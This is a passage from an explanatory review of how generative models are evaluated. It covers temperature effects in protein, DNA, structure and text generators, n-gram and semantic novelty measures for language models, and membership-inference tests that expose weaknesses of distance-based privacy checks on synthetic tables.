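Heating seems to improve everything here, whereas it ruined the pictures of digits. At β = 8 the sampler matches the autoencoder's novelty with about a seventh of its composition divergence, which Alswaidan and Varner regard as their strongest result. Every sequence from all four rows also passed a test against the family's profile hidden Markov model, a statistical description biologists use to recognise members, so this test can't rank the generators.

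### Letters lost in the conversion

Even replay, which adds no noise, loses about 25 of the 71 letters in the round trip from letters to numbers and back.

The scaling in step 3 probably causes most of this loss. Two natural members of the family agree at only about 23% of positions, so a typical sequence is about 7 units from the family average. Step 3 shrinks that distance to 1. According to Varner's description of the same procedure, step 5 adds the shrunken difference to the family average without scaling it back up.

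Suppose half the family has glycine at some position, 10% has alanine, and a stored sequence has alanine. Shrinking by a factor of 7 gives alanine 0.10 + 0.90/7 = 0.23 and glycine 0.50 − 0.50/7 = 0.43, so the decoder outputs glycine. The decoder keeps a less common letter only if its share is within about 17 percentage points of the most common letter's share. Decoded sequences therefore drift towards the consensus, the sequence made of the most common letter at each position.

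The distance from the average grows with the length of the protein, so longer proteins should lose more letters. Varner's results for eight families fit this prediction well. The distances below are estimates based on the average identity between family members and ignore gaps in the alignment. The last column is for a β of about twice β*, the warm setting that Varner calls generation.

| Family | Length | Estimated distance from average | Identity after replay | Composition KL, replay | Composition KL, warm sampler |
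|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zinc finger | 23 | 4 | 94% | 0.007 | 0.013 |
| WW | 31 | 4 | 82% | 0.024 | 0.008 |
| Beta defensin | 36 | 5 | 84% | 0.020 | 0.022 |
| SH3 | 48 | 6 | 77% | 0.030 | 0.036 |
| Kunitz | 53 | 6 | 83% | 0.023 | 0.013 |
| RNA recognition | 71 | 7 | 65% | 0.133 | 0.060 |
| PDZ | 83 | 8 | 64% | 0.041 | 0.038 |
| Protein kinase | 262 | 13 | 52% | 0.054 | 0.035 |

### Why the composition improves with heat

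Alswaidan and Varner's explanation is that at a lower β the sampler's weights spread over more stored sequences, so its outputs reflect the family consensus instead of the peculiarities of individual members. But replay's outputs are already too close to the consensus. Moving closer would remove more of the rarer letters, which should raise the divergence at each position, yet the divergence fell from 7.52 to 2.92.

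The conversion step suggests a different explanation. The noise has a length of about √(59/β), which is 0.9 at the cool setting (β = 77) and 2.7 at the warm one (β = 8). Adding this noise to a stored vector of length 1 puts an output about 1.3 units from the family average at the cool setting and 2.9 at the warm one, compared with 7 for a real sequence. Raising the temperature therefore restores some of the variation that the scaling removed, and the decoder produces more of the rarer letters.

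Varner's results for the zinc finger, SH3 and defensin families support this. The conversion loses relatively little in these families, and replay has a lower divergence than the warm sampler. PDZ fits less well, since the conversion loses about as much there as in the RNA recognition family, but heating hardly helps.

Varner also tested a control that does not attend to stored sequences. It adds noise matching the family's spread to the consensus and decodes the result. Its composition divergence was lower than the sampler's in six of the eight families, including RNA recognition, where it was 0.013 against 0.060. In another control, Varner shuffled each column of the alignment separately, which keeps the letters at every position but breaks up the sequences. In all eight families, the sampler's divergence was no higher with the shuffled alignments than with the real ones.

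Part of Alswaidan and Varner's explanation may still be right. At the cool setting, each of the 30 chains stays near its starting sequence, so the outputs draw on at most 30 stored sequences, while warm chains visit more. In the WW family, which has 420 sequences, the divergence was 0.046 at the cool setting, 0.024 for replay and 0.008 at the warm setting. One could test this directly by stretching every output back by the family's typical distance before decoding and seeing whether heating still helps.

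The correlation of mutual information is also hard to interpret. For the RNA recognition family, Varner reports the same composition divergence and identity as the earlier paper, to three decimal places, so both papers almost certainly scored the same sequences. But the correlation is 0.53 in one and 0.871 in the other. Varner adds one to every count before estimating frequencies and compares only pairs of different positions, which may explain the difference.

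The shuffled alignments have no real links between positions, yet the sampler's correlation on them was never more than 0.08 below its correlation on the real ones. For RNA recognition, it was 0.48 on the shuffled alignments and 0.53 on the real ones. Much of the score probably comes from spurious links that appear between variable positions in small samples.

### Novelty and identity can disagree

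Between β = 77 and β = 8, novelty more than doubled while identity fell by only 8 percentage points. Novelty is calculated from the vectors before decoding, so it includes all the noise. With d = 59, the formula for the digits, 1 − 1/√(1 + d/β), gives 0.25 and 0.65, close to the reported 0.243 and 0.623. Identity is calculated from the letters after decoding, which removes most of the noise at positions where one amino acid dominates, because the noise rarely changes which amino acid has the highest number.

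The two measures can even give opposite results. The Potts model's kinases look like near-copies by their novelty of 0.22, but they matched their closest stored sequence at only 35% of positions, less than the 38% average for natural kinases. The novelty score uses only 34 of the 5,240 numbers that describe a kinase, and most mutations barely affect those 34. The low sequence match strengthens Varner's argument that 37 kinase sequences are enough to learn the links between positions.

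### The natural range as a yardstick

To judge whether 54% identity is high or low, Varner measured how closely each natural sequence resembles its nearest relative in the same family. This is the usual comparison with fresh real data, with each natural sequence held out in turn.

| Family | Warm sampler, average | Natural, average | Natural, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zinc finger | 55.7% | 47.9% | 30–57% |
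| WW | 56.2% | 60.1% | 39–81% |
| Beta defensin | 65.5% | 58.4% | 33–78% |
| SH3 | 59.3% | 50.6% | 29–71% |
| Kunitz | 60.7% | 56.8% | 36–79% |
| RNA recognition | 53.8% | 39.7% | 25–80% |
| PDZ | 54.3% | 52.6% | 22–81% |
| Protein kinase | 51.5% | 38.1% | 28–45% |

Varner concludes that the sampler stays within the natural range in seven families, all except kinases, where it is at 0.515 against a natural maximum of 0.454. This is a lenient standard, because the range runs from the lowest to the highest value and one pair of close relatives can widen it greatly. The sampler's average is above the natural average in seven of the eight families. In the RNA recognition, zinc finger and kinase families, it is also above the 90th percentile of natural sequences.

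These outputs are unusually close to the stored sequences, but they are not copies. None matched a stored sequence at more than 90% of positions, and the defensins were the only family in which a noticeable share, 6%, exceeded 80%. A sequence near the consensus resembles most members of the family without reproducing any of them. The generated kinases matched their consensus at 73% of positions, more than any other family. They are also the longest proteins, so they lose the most in the conversion. Their identity barely changed with temperature, at 52% for replay, 53% at the cool setting and 52% at the warm one.

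Other generators seem to have the opposite problem. Varner reports that sequences from a profile hidden Markov model and from the MSA Transformer, a neural network trained on millions of alignments, had 9% to 59% identity to their closest stored sequence. In several families this identity was below the lowest value for natural sequences, and Varner concludes that the generated sequences fell outside the family.

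The way Varner prepared these sequences may explain much of the drop. Both generators produce proteins of varying length, and Varner cut them or padded them with alanine to fit the alignment instead of realigning them. One missing letter then shifts every later position, which can make a close match look poor. Longer proteins have more places for such a shift, and the hidden Markov model's identity falls with each increase in length, from 42% for the 23-letter zinc finger to 11% for the 262-letter kinase. Varner acknowledges that padding also inflated the composition divergence of EvoDiff, a diffusion model whose kinases were about 60 letters too short.

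The Potts model works on aligned positions and avoids this problem. It had a lower composition divergence than the sampler in six of the eight families, and its identity was closer to the natural average in five. It takes minutes to fit, while the sampler produces 150 sequences within five seconds.

### What the computational checks can show

A protein sequence can have the right amino acids and still not fold, so Varner used ESMFold, a neural network, to predict structures for 50 generated and 50 natural sequences from each family. ESMFold's confidence scores for generated and natural sequences were statistically indistinguishable in six families, and were lower for generated sequences only in SH3. In six families, the predicted structures of generated sequences were also closer to the family's reference structure than those of natural sequences. AlphaFold2, a second predictor, gave similar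 results but did not show lower confidence in SH3.

Generated proteins that look better than natural ones are a reason for caution, because structure predictors learn from natural sequences and may favour typical ones. Varner tested this within each family and found only a weak relation between closeness to the consensus and predicted quality. But all the generated sequences are fairly typical, so the test can't rule out a general preference for typical sequences. Running the noisy-consensus sequences through the same predictors would be a more decisive test, which Varner leaves for future work.

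Laboratory data on single mutations provide a more independent check. In deep mutational scanning, researchers make thousands of one-letter changes to a protein and measure which ones it tolerates. Varner looked up the generated substitutions in published data for two protein families and compared them with random substitutions at the same positions.

| Family | Generated substitutions tolerated | Random substitutions at the same positions |
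|---|---|---|
| PDZ | 91.7% | 84.3% |
| SH3 | 90.4% | 74.9% |

The sampler therefore chooses amino acids better than chance does, even after accounting for its preference for positions that tolerate change. Whole proteins are harder to judge because each generated PDZ sequence had about 29 substitutions that Varner could look up. If each substitution had an independent 91.7% chance of being harmless, only about 8% of the sequences would contain no harmful change. Real substitutions interact, and some compensate for others, so the true share could be much higher or lower. Varner did not make any of the proteins and says that only experiments can show whether they work.

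### A trained DNA model

Temperature has a more familiar role in trained models, where it reshapes the probabilities a network has learned. In *D3LM*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model on about 80,000 stretches of mammalian DNA that help to control genes, each 2,048 letters long. The model starts with blanks and fills them in over 50 steps, in blocks of six letters and in random order. The temperature τ works as it does when a language model chooses words.

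Their main measure of quality is a Fréchet distance between embeddings of generated and real DNA. The embeddings come from Sei, a network that predicts how DNA regulates genes.

| DNA | Distance to real DNA |
|---|---|
| τ = 0.9 | 38.50 |
| τ = 1.0 | 14.31 |
| τ = 1.1 | 10.92 |
| τ = 1.2 | 14.74 |
| Real DNA | 7.85 |
| Random letters | 122.97 |

An intermediate temperature works best, and cooling worsens the results more than heating does. A network that had learned the distribution perfectly would do best at τ = 1, so an optimum near 1.1 suggests that this one generates its most probable sequences slightly too often. Yang and colleagues compared temperatures using the same evaluation as in their main comparison with other models, which gives their chosen setting a small advantage. Even at τ = 1, the model outperforms the best competing model, which scored 29.16.

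Diversity is much less informative. Yang and colleagues measure it as the average number of single-letter edits needed to turn one output into another. It rose from 1,513 at τ = 0.9 to 1,532 at τ = 1.2, while real DNA scores 1,529 and random letters score 1,537. Real and random DNA differ by only eight edits because any two long strings written in the same four letters need about 1,500. Random letters also have the highest novelty, at 1,491 edits from the closest training sequence, compared with 1,470 for real DNA.

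One published strategy, which changed the order in which the model filled in the blanks, produced extremely diverse sequences with a distance of 3,848, far worse than random letters. Natural DNA has roughly equal amounts of the letters G and C, but these sequences had nearly 13 times as much of one as of the other.

### A trained model of protein structures

Cheng, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Variable-Length Generative Protein Design via Generalized Poisson Flow*, built a model that generates a protein's backbone shape and sets its length during generation. A noise scale works like a temperature, controlling how much randomness enters during sampling.

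Their quality check tests whether some real sequence could fold into the generated shape. One program proposes eight sequences for the shape, and ESMFold predicts how each would fold. The shape counts as designable if the best prediction lies within 2 ångströms of it. To measure diversity, they group the designable shapes into clusters and divide the number of clusters by the number of designable shapes. The last column shows the product of the two scores, which is the number of distinct designable shapes per 100 outputs.

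| Noise scale | Designable | Diversity | Distinct designable shapes per 100 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 97.7% | 0.27 | 26 |
| 0.35 | 96.1% | 0.26 | 25 |
| 0.50 | 82.6% | 0.45 | 37 |

The coolest setting gives the highest quality, but the warmest gives about 40% more distinct usable shapes for the same number of outputs, even though one in six of its shapes fails. A setting of 0.50 suits a laboratory that can easily discard failures by computer, while one that has to build every design might choose 0.30. This comparison is fair only if all three runs had the same number of outputs, because the ratio of clusters to shapes tends to fall as a sample grows.

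### Novelty among the outputs that work

Cheng and colleagues measure diversity only among designable shapes, but they average novelty over all outputs. A shape that no protein could adopt can, for that reason, resemble nothing in the databases, which raises the generator's novelty score. FrameDiff, an older generator in their comparison, scores slightly higher on novelty than their own model, but only 65% of its shapes are designable.

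The invented example below shows how this affects comparisons between temperatures. Failed outputs have a novelty of 0.9, and an output counts as new if its novelty is above 0.3.

| Temperature | Pass the quality check | Mean novelty, all outputs | Mean novelty, passing outputs | Good and new, per 100 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 0.24 | 0.20 | 10 |
| Medium | 70% | 0.55 | 0.40 | 55 |
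| High | 5% | 0.88 | 0.50 | 5 |

Average novelty across all outputs is highest at the high temperature, where almost all outputs fail. *LineageFlow* scores only proteins with a confidently predicted structure, which removes the failed outputs from the average, but the high temperature still has the highest average novelty, based on five outputs. An evaluator should therefore also report the pass rate, or count the outputs that are both good and new.

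The hidden Markov model used as a quality check passed every sequence in the RNA recognition test, so novelty was the same among passing outputs as among all outputs. A structure predictor is stricter, but it may reject proteins because they are unlike those it was trained on, which would remove some of the most original designs. A stricter filter makes the result depend more on the predictor's training data.

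### Evidence from the laboratory

Russ and colleagues (2020) ran the clearest laboratory test of temperature in *An evolution-based model for designing chorismate mutase enzymes*. They fitted a Potts model to natural versions of an enzyme that bacteria need to make certain amino acids, and sampled new sequences at the model's own temperature and at two lower ones. They put genes for these sequences into *E. coli* that lacked the enzyme and measured which ones restored growth.

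About 30% of the designed enzymes worked. Cooler sampling favours sequences with a low energy under the model, and these were more likely to work. Designs that kept only the letter frequencies at each position, without the links between positions, failed. A generator could therefore score almost perfectly on composition and per-position KL and still produce no working enzyme.

Lowering the sampling temperature improved the enzymes, while raising it slightly improved the DNA model. These results are compatible because each change corrects a different error. Russ and colleagues regularised their model to avoid overfitting a limited set of sequences, which left it too permissive at the temperature used in fitting. The distribution learned by Yang and colleagues' network appears to be slightly too narrow. The teams also used different measures. Growth depends on whether a single sequence works,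 so a sampler at low temperature can do well by repeating a few safe designs. Fréchet distance depends on the whole set of outputs, so the same sampler scores worse because of the sequences it leaves out.

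## What happens to generated text as the temperature rises?

Literal copying is easiest to check in text, because a program can search the training corpus for any run of words. The usual score is the share of an output's n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that never occur in the corpus.

Suppose the corpus consists of two sentences, "the old man sat by the fire" and "she slept in the chair by the window". A model then writes "the old man slept in the chair by the fire".

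| n | n-grams in the output | Not in the corpus | Unseen share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 9 | 1 | 11% |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| 4 | 7 | 4 | 57% |
| 5 | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| 6 | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| 7 | 4 | 4 | 100% |

The only new word pair is "man slept". Nearly all English writing consists of familiar words and word pairs, so matching short sequences makes original writing look copied. No seven-word sequence matches, although the sentence is two training sentences joined together. Matching longer sequences also misses paraphrases. "A woman dozed in an armchair beside a window" describes the same scene as the second training sentence, but even its word pairs are all new.

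A second score does not require choosing n. For each word in the output, it gives the length of the longest run of words that ends there and also occurs in the corpus. In the example, these lengths are 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 3, so the mean is 3 and the longest match is 6 words.

### Matches in a real corpus

Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, computed both scores for Pythia-12B, a language model with 12 billion parameters. They sampled 500 texts of 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) each and searched the model's training corpus, the 334-billion-token Pile, for matches.

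Their first baseline, the Pile's own held-out documents, was contaminated. About 2.4% of the 1,000-token excerpts appeared whole in the training data, and a quarter shared a run of 50 tokens with it. They therefore used Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile was collected. In these, 98% of 10-grams were unseen, compared with 93% in the model's text. However, the model's text had more unseen token pairs, at 8% compared with 5% in the human text.

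Some of the long matches were software licences and standard lines of code. One 64-token passage from the Apache licence appears about 45,000 times in the Pile. Programmers copy such passages too, so a long match is not always a fault.

### Cooler sampling copies more

Merrill and colleagues repeated the measurement at several temperatures.

| Text | Mean match length | Longest match |
|---|---|---|
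| T = 0.5 | 14.22 | 983 |
| T = 0.85 | 10.18 | 969 |
| T = 0.9 | 11.05 | 1,000 |
| T = 0.95 | 6.55 | 418 |
| T = 1 | 6.19 | 376 |
| T = 1.05 | 5.08 | 313 |
| T = 1.1 | 4.34 | 375 |
| New human text | 4.74 | 66 |

At T = 1.1 the mean match is shorter than in human text, but the longest match is more than five times as long as the longest in human text. A few long copies largely determine the mean, because match lengths within a copied passage rise from 1 to the passage's full length. One wholly copied text among the 500 adds about 1.0 to the mean, while a copied passage of 100 tokens adds only 0.01. A single extra copied text could explain why the mean was higher at T = 0.9 than at T = 0.85.

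At a temperature of zero, 69% of 10-grams were unseen, about the same as the 71% at 0.5. The 69% is weak evidence, because a model that always picks the most probable token and has no prompt writes the same text every time.

*Surprise Masking* (2026) shows that cooling has such a large effect because the probability of a whole passage at a new temperature depends on how each of its tokens ranks among the alternatives. The table gives the chance that a model exactly reproduces a 20-word training passage when it has three candidates at each step, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, as in the first section.

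| T | Every word ranks first | One word ranks second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0001% | 0.00007% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 5.7% | 0.8% |
| 0.2 | 87% | 0.6% |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature makes the model almost certain to produce the first passage. It makes the second more likely only up to a point, and at temperature zero the model can never produce it. Sampling at a low temperature therefore copies the passages the model has memorized best and loses those it has memorized slightly less well.

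Many systems also cut off unlikely words. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable candidates, and nucleus (top-p) sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to p. Both reduced novelty in Merrill and colleagues' tests. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of Nucleus Sampling on Mitigating Text Memorization* (2024) tested two models trained on texts duplicated a known number of times, and found that loosening the cut-off does little to reduce copying of strongly memorised passages. If each next word has a probability of 99.9%, a cut-off of p = 0.95 leaves only that word, and even with no cut-off the model reproduces a 20-word passage intact 98% of the time.

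Temperature can also be used during training, where it has a different effect. In *Memory Dial*, Zhang and Emami (2026) mixed the ordinary training loss with one computed at a temperature of 0.1, which rewards very confident predictions. As they gave the second loss more weight, accuracy on 50 test questions planted in the training data rose in all 30 combinations of model and benchmark, while accuracy on unseen questions stayed about the same.

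### Adding quality to the score

An early study, *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021), found that raising the temperature, k or p increased novelty and lowered quality. Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, put the two into one number. If o is the unseen share of an output's n-grams and q is its quality on a scale from 0 to 1, then

novelty = 2 · o · q / (o + q)

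This is the harmonic mean, which stays low if either part is low. An output with o = 0.9 and q = 0.1 scores 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.5.

The three tasks were finishing a children's story, writing a line of poetry to instructions, and solving a practical problem with odd household objects. The models came from two families with public training data, OLMo and Pythia. Another model, GPT-4o, graded quality from 1 to 5. Its grades correlated at 0.53 to 0.62 with the average of two human graders, who agreed with each other at 0.70 to 0.78.

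For the temperature experiment, they gave OLMo-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, 250 prompts per task. These are the results for n = 5:

| T | Stories: quality | Stories: unseen share | Stories: novelty | Poetry: novelty | Household objects: novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.743 | 0.298 | 0.403 | 0.130 | 0.394 |
| 0.75 | 0.786 | 0.321 | 0.437 | 0.176 | 0.435 |
| 1 | 0.766 | 0.374 | 0.477 | 0.258 | 0.434 |
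| 1.5 | 0.564 | 0.478 | 0.459 | 0.330 | 0.416 |
| 2 | 0.284 | 0.549 | 0.302 | 0.327 | 0.370 |

Novelty rises and then falls as quality collapses. Padmakumar and colleagues call this effect U-shaped, but the curve they describe is an upside-down U.

They attribute the rise to a growing unseen share. That fits the stories, but in the other two tasks the first increase came mainly from quality. Between temperatures of 0.5 and 0.75, the unseen share for poetry fell from 0.355 to 0.352, while quality rose from 0.237 to 0.368. For household objects, the unseen share rose by 0.007 and quality by 0.045.

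The best temperature also depends on the sequence length, n. For stories, it was 1.5 when n was 4 and 1 when n was 5 or 6. For poetry with n = 4, novelty was still rising at a temperature of 2. The temperature an evaluator picks from such a curve therefore depends partly on an earlier choice of n.

### People, machines and requests for novelty

Padmakumar and colleagues conclude that text from language models is less novel than human text. The table compares the reference answers in each data set with text from OLMo-7B and from a version trained further to follow instructions, again for n = 5.

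| Task | Reference answers | OLMo-7B | OLMo-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.503 | 0.477 | 0.547 |
| Poetry | 0.363 | 0.258 | 0.594 |
| Household objects | 0.728 | 0.434 | 0.560 |

The conclusion holds for the base model, but two of the baselines don't represent human originality well. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the reference stories. The lines of poetry came from poetry websites and Reddit, so the training corpus may well contain some of them, which would lower their unseen share. The household task shows the clearest gap, mostly in quality, where the reference answers score 0.908 and OLMo-7B scores 0.458.

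As with proteins, the score also depends on the corpus searched. Of the 5-grams in the reference stories, 36% were absent from Dolma, OLMo's corpus, and 52% were absent from the Pile.

Asking for novelty hardly helped. In one method, the researchers defined a novel answer in the prompt and told the instruction-trained model to avoid common phrases from its training data. In the other, they ran three rounds and each time banned the ideas the model had already used. Both methods lowered quality in all three tasks. At n = 5, novelty changed by less than 0.02 for stories and poetry, and the direct request lowered it by 0.074 for household objects. Instruction training had a much larger effect, raising novelty for poetry from 0.258 to 0.594.

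### Rare phrases and good phrases

A sequence of words may be new because nobody would want to write it. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) collected 8,618 ratings from 26 professional writers, who judged expressions from *New Yorker* fiction and from stories by language models. An expression counted as creative if it was original, made sense on its own and fitted its context.

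Rarer word sequences were more likely to be creative, but about 91% of ratings in the rarest quarter did not call the expression creative. This is less of a failure than it seems, because only 7% of all ratings called an expression original. It is more revealing that about a quarter of the creative expressions were less rare than average. One was "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", which uses common words in a common order.

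Saakyan and colleagues found that in text from two OLMo models, rarer expressions were less likely to fit their context. They found no such link in the human stories. This suggests that an n-gram score means something different for the two kinds of text, so comparing their scores can mislead even if both are scored against the same corpus.

### Searching by meaning

A warmer sampler can raise the n-gram score just by replacing words with synonyms. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, a study accepted at a workshop of the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, search for matching content instead. They applied the method to SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small models whose pretraining data are public:

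1. Split the whole pretraining corpus into passages of 512 tokens and embed each one.
2. Find the 100 passages closest to each output.
3. Cut the output into pieces of 50 to 500 tokens, and use a more precise network to find the highest similarity between each piece and those passages.
4. Divide by the median similarity of human text that the models never saw.

A score of 1 means the output is as close to the corpus as new human writing is, and a higher score means less novelty. A piece with a raw similarity of 0.6 scores 1.2 if the human median is 0.5. The score divides by the human median because raw similarity varies with length and subject, even for text known to be new.

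The study found that the models drew on their training data over much longer stretches than word matching had detected. Novelty varied with the task, and correct answers to school mathematics problems were closest to the training data because there are few ways to write them. Instruction training increased novelty. Larger SmolLM2 models produced less novel text than smaller ones, which agrees with Merrill and colleagues' results for Pythia.

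The evidence for the third finding is incomplete because Davydov and colleagues searched the pretraining corpus but not the examples used for instruction training. When asked how many people are in its family, one model replied with an apology and an explanation that it was an AI. That reply scored 0.52, about half the similarity of human text, although instruction training teaches models to give such replies. Padmakumar and colleagues included this later training data in their search and still found that OLMo became more original. The finding may therefore hold, but the size of the effect for SmolLM is uncertain.

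Noise would also count as novel, so the task comparisons included only answers graded as correct. The grading was imperfect. For a question about swallowing gum, the reference answer was that it passes through the digestive system. The instruction-trained model warned of a blockage, and its answer was counted as correct and highly novel, with a score of 0.51. The base model replied "Swallowing gum is not harmful" and scored 4.88.

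In an informal check, one person compared 149 pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote which. Their judgment of which answer was more novel or creative matched the score in 83% of the pairs.

### When the text falls apart

Generated text tends to be repetitive at low temperatures and incoherent at high ones. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) found that always choosing the most probable words leads to repetition, while unrestricted sampling sometimes picks improbable words, for which the model's probabilities are unreliable. One such sample included a made-up bird species, the "umidauda". *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages* (2026) cites earlier evidence that text from GPT-2 and Pythia shifts sharply from repetitive to incoherent. But its own experiments with a simple artificial language found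 no apparent critical temperature.

Text can become incoherent suddenly as the temperature rises because the vocabulary is so large that wrong words can be likely in total even when each one is very unlikely. If the right word scores 18 points above each of 128,000 wrong ones, its probability is 99.8% at T = 1, 89% at T = 1.3, 56% at T = 1.5 and 6% at T = 2.

Models differ in how soon their output degrades as the temperature rises. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) tested thirteen models on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. Between T = 0.7 and T = 1.3, six models lost 17 to 38 percentage points of accuracy, and the other seven lost at most 10. The failing models kept generating text until they reached the length limit or never stated an answer. Hermes-3 lost half as much accuracy as Llama-3.1-8B, which started from the same base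 model, so further training can change how much accuracy a model loses.

The cut-off rule also matters at high temperatures. In the example above, nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 at T = 2 would keep about 121,000 of the wrong words, because it needs them to reach 95% of the total probability. Min-p sampling would remove them all, because it drops any word whose probability is below a set fraction of the top word's. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) found a similar difference in real models. At T = 2, top-p, top-k and plain sampling scored 1.0 to 2.1 for quality at the start of the text, while min-p scored about 4. Another rule, top-nσ, scored 5.7, although 26% of its texts still fell into loops. Readers of a report on novelty therefore learn little from the temperature unless the report also gives the cut-off rule.

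Temperature affects vocabulary less. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) measured the share of distinct words in a sliding 100-word window, for English and Czech texts from several models. The share was at least as high at T = 1 as at T = 0 in every case except DeepSeek's Czech texts. Some models, including several from Anthropic, were close to the human share at both settings, so temperature is only one influence on vocabulary.

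### Sorting programs

Computer programs can be used to check whether variety in wording reflects variety in ideas. In *Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity*, Sohail and Ali (2025) had gpt-4o write list-sorting programs at temperatures from 0.75 to 1.1. They described each program by whether its output was correct, which basic operations it used, and how its memory use and running time grew with the length of the list.

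Sampling at higher temperatures produced programs with a wider range of operations, but not many different types of algorithm. Two programs can use different operations and still follow the same method. For example, a bubble sort that counts down uses subtraction, while one that counts up uses addition. Every program that ran sorted its input correctly. Larger models produced more variety at a fixed temperature of 1.

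This small test used one simple problem and a narrow range of temperatures. Sohail and Ali also compared the programs with one another, not with the training data, so the result concerns diversity. The result still suggests that a rising n-gram score for code may mostly reflect new ways of writing the same few algorithms.

### MAUVE

*MAUVE* (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) is a whole-distribution score for text. It embeds human and generated texts, sorts them all into about 500 clusters, and calculates the share of human texts and the share of generated texts that fall in each cluster. It then computes the KL divergence from each set of shares to a range of mixtures of the two, and combines the results into a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the shares are identical. GPT-2 scored 0.02 when it always chose the most probable word, 0.88 with plain sampling and 0.94 with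 nucleus sampling. MAUVE's ranking of models and settings agreed closely with human judgements of how natural the text was.

Like the Fréchet distance, MAUVE does not catch copying: a model that recited a varied selection of real articles would score close to 1.

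## Can a model pass these checks and still give away its training data?

A synthetic table can reveal that a person's record was in the training data even if no row resembles that record. Researchers test for this with membership inference, in which an attacker who knows the person's record tries to work out whether the generator was trained on it. Membership alone can be sensitive. If a clinic builds a synthetic table from its HIV patients' records, anyone who can show that a neighbour was in the training data learns that the neighbour has HIV.

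The strongest tests on tables work by retraining:

1. Train many copies of the generator on samples of real data, with the target record in half of the samples.
2. Draw a synthetic table from each copy.
3. Train a classifier to predict from a table whether the target record was in the sample.
4. Try the classifier on new tables.

Membership inference is usually scored by AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a table made with the record above one made without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1. Distance to the closest record only measures how similar the synthetic and training rows are. Membership inference can also pick up other traces that a record leaves in the table.

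### Private by one test, exposed by the other

Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *The DCR Delusion* (DCR stands for distance to closest record). They used three generators: IndHist, which samples each column separately; BayNet, which learns links between columns; and CTGAN, an adversarial network. They trained each on US census records, Portuguese bank records and UK census records, and produced more than 10,000 synthetic tables.

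The pass mark comes from industry practice. The evaluator measures the distance from each synthetic row to its closest training row and takes the 5th percentile of these distances. The table counts as private if this value is at least as large as the same percentile for held-out rows. A stricter version also sets conditions on exact matches and on the ratio between the closest and second-closest distances.

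In seven of the nine combinations of generator and data, every table passed both versions. In the other two, 12% of BayNet's tables for the UK census and 0.4% of its tables for the bank failed the stricter version. Yao and colleagues then attacked the 100 most unusual records in each combination. In most combinations, the attacks reached an AUC of at least 0.6 on a large share of these records, and above 0.8 on some. With 500 tables made with a record and 500 made without it, chance would move an AUC by only about 0.02. The attacks worked just as well on the tables that passed as on the full set.

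Unusual records may be easier to attack than most. In *A consensus privacy metrics framework for synthetic data* (Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues, 2025), a panel of privacy experts advised against testing only records chosen in advance as vulnerable. Yao and colleagues partly address this objection by also attacking all 1,000 training records for BayNet on the US census. The AUC was at least 0.6 for 200 of them and at least 0.8 for 54, although every table had passed the checks. Moving the pass mark anywhere between the lowest distance and the 10th percentile did not change the results.

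Yao and colleagues also trained ten models each of TabDDPM and ClavaDDPM, two diffusion models for tables, and generated one synthetic table from each model. All 20 tables passed the distance test. For each model, they ran an attack that tried to tell 200 training records from 200 others, and counted how many training records it identified before it first mistook one of the others for a training record. Guessing would identify about one of the 200, or 0.5%. With only the synthetic table, the attack identified more than 5% for most models and more than 10% for some. With access to the model itself, it identified more than 20% for all the TabDDPM models and for over half of the ClavaDDPM models.

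The average distance to the closest record did no better as a sliding scale. If distance measured privacy, tables farther from the training data would be harder to attack, and the correlation between distance and attack success would be strongly negative. The correlations were:

| Generator | Attack using the table only | Attack using the model |
|---|---|---|
| TabDDPM | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| ClavaDDPM | 0.10 | −0.03 |

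The largest correlation has the wrong sign. But each correlation uses ten tables from one generator, too few to rule out a moderate relation in either direction. The successful attacks on tables that passed the checks are much stronger evidence.

### One copied value

In the experiments with the three older generators, the trained attack had an AUC of 0.94 on the most exposed record, that of the only person in the US census data whose native country was "Holland-Netherlands". That country appeared in 92% of CTGAN's tables when this person was in the training data and in none when they were not. A rule that looked only for the country would have an AUC of 0.96, slightly better than the trained attack.

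An invented example shows why the distance test misses this.

| Record | Age | Country | Job | Marital status | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed person | 30s | Netherlands | Sales | Married | Full time |
| Another training record | 60s | United States | Farming | Widowed | Full time |
| Synthetic row | 60s | Netherlands | Farming | Widowed | Part time |

The synthetic row differs from the exposed person's record in four columns and from the other training record in two, so its closest record is someone else's, at an ordinary distance. The real data have 15 columns, so one copied value affects the distance even less there. Yao and colleagues found that the rows with the telltale country were not the synthetic rows closest to the exposed person. PRIVET, which scores outputs one at a time, would probably miss the leak too, because it starts from the same distances.

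Some distance measures cannot detect a copied value because they ignore its column. *Categorical Prior Lock-in* (2026) describes a privacy screen that leaves out all categorical columns, so a copied country value would not affect the result. The study runs two membership attacks alongside the screen.

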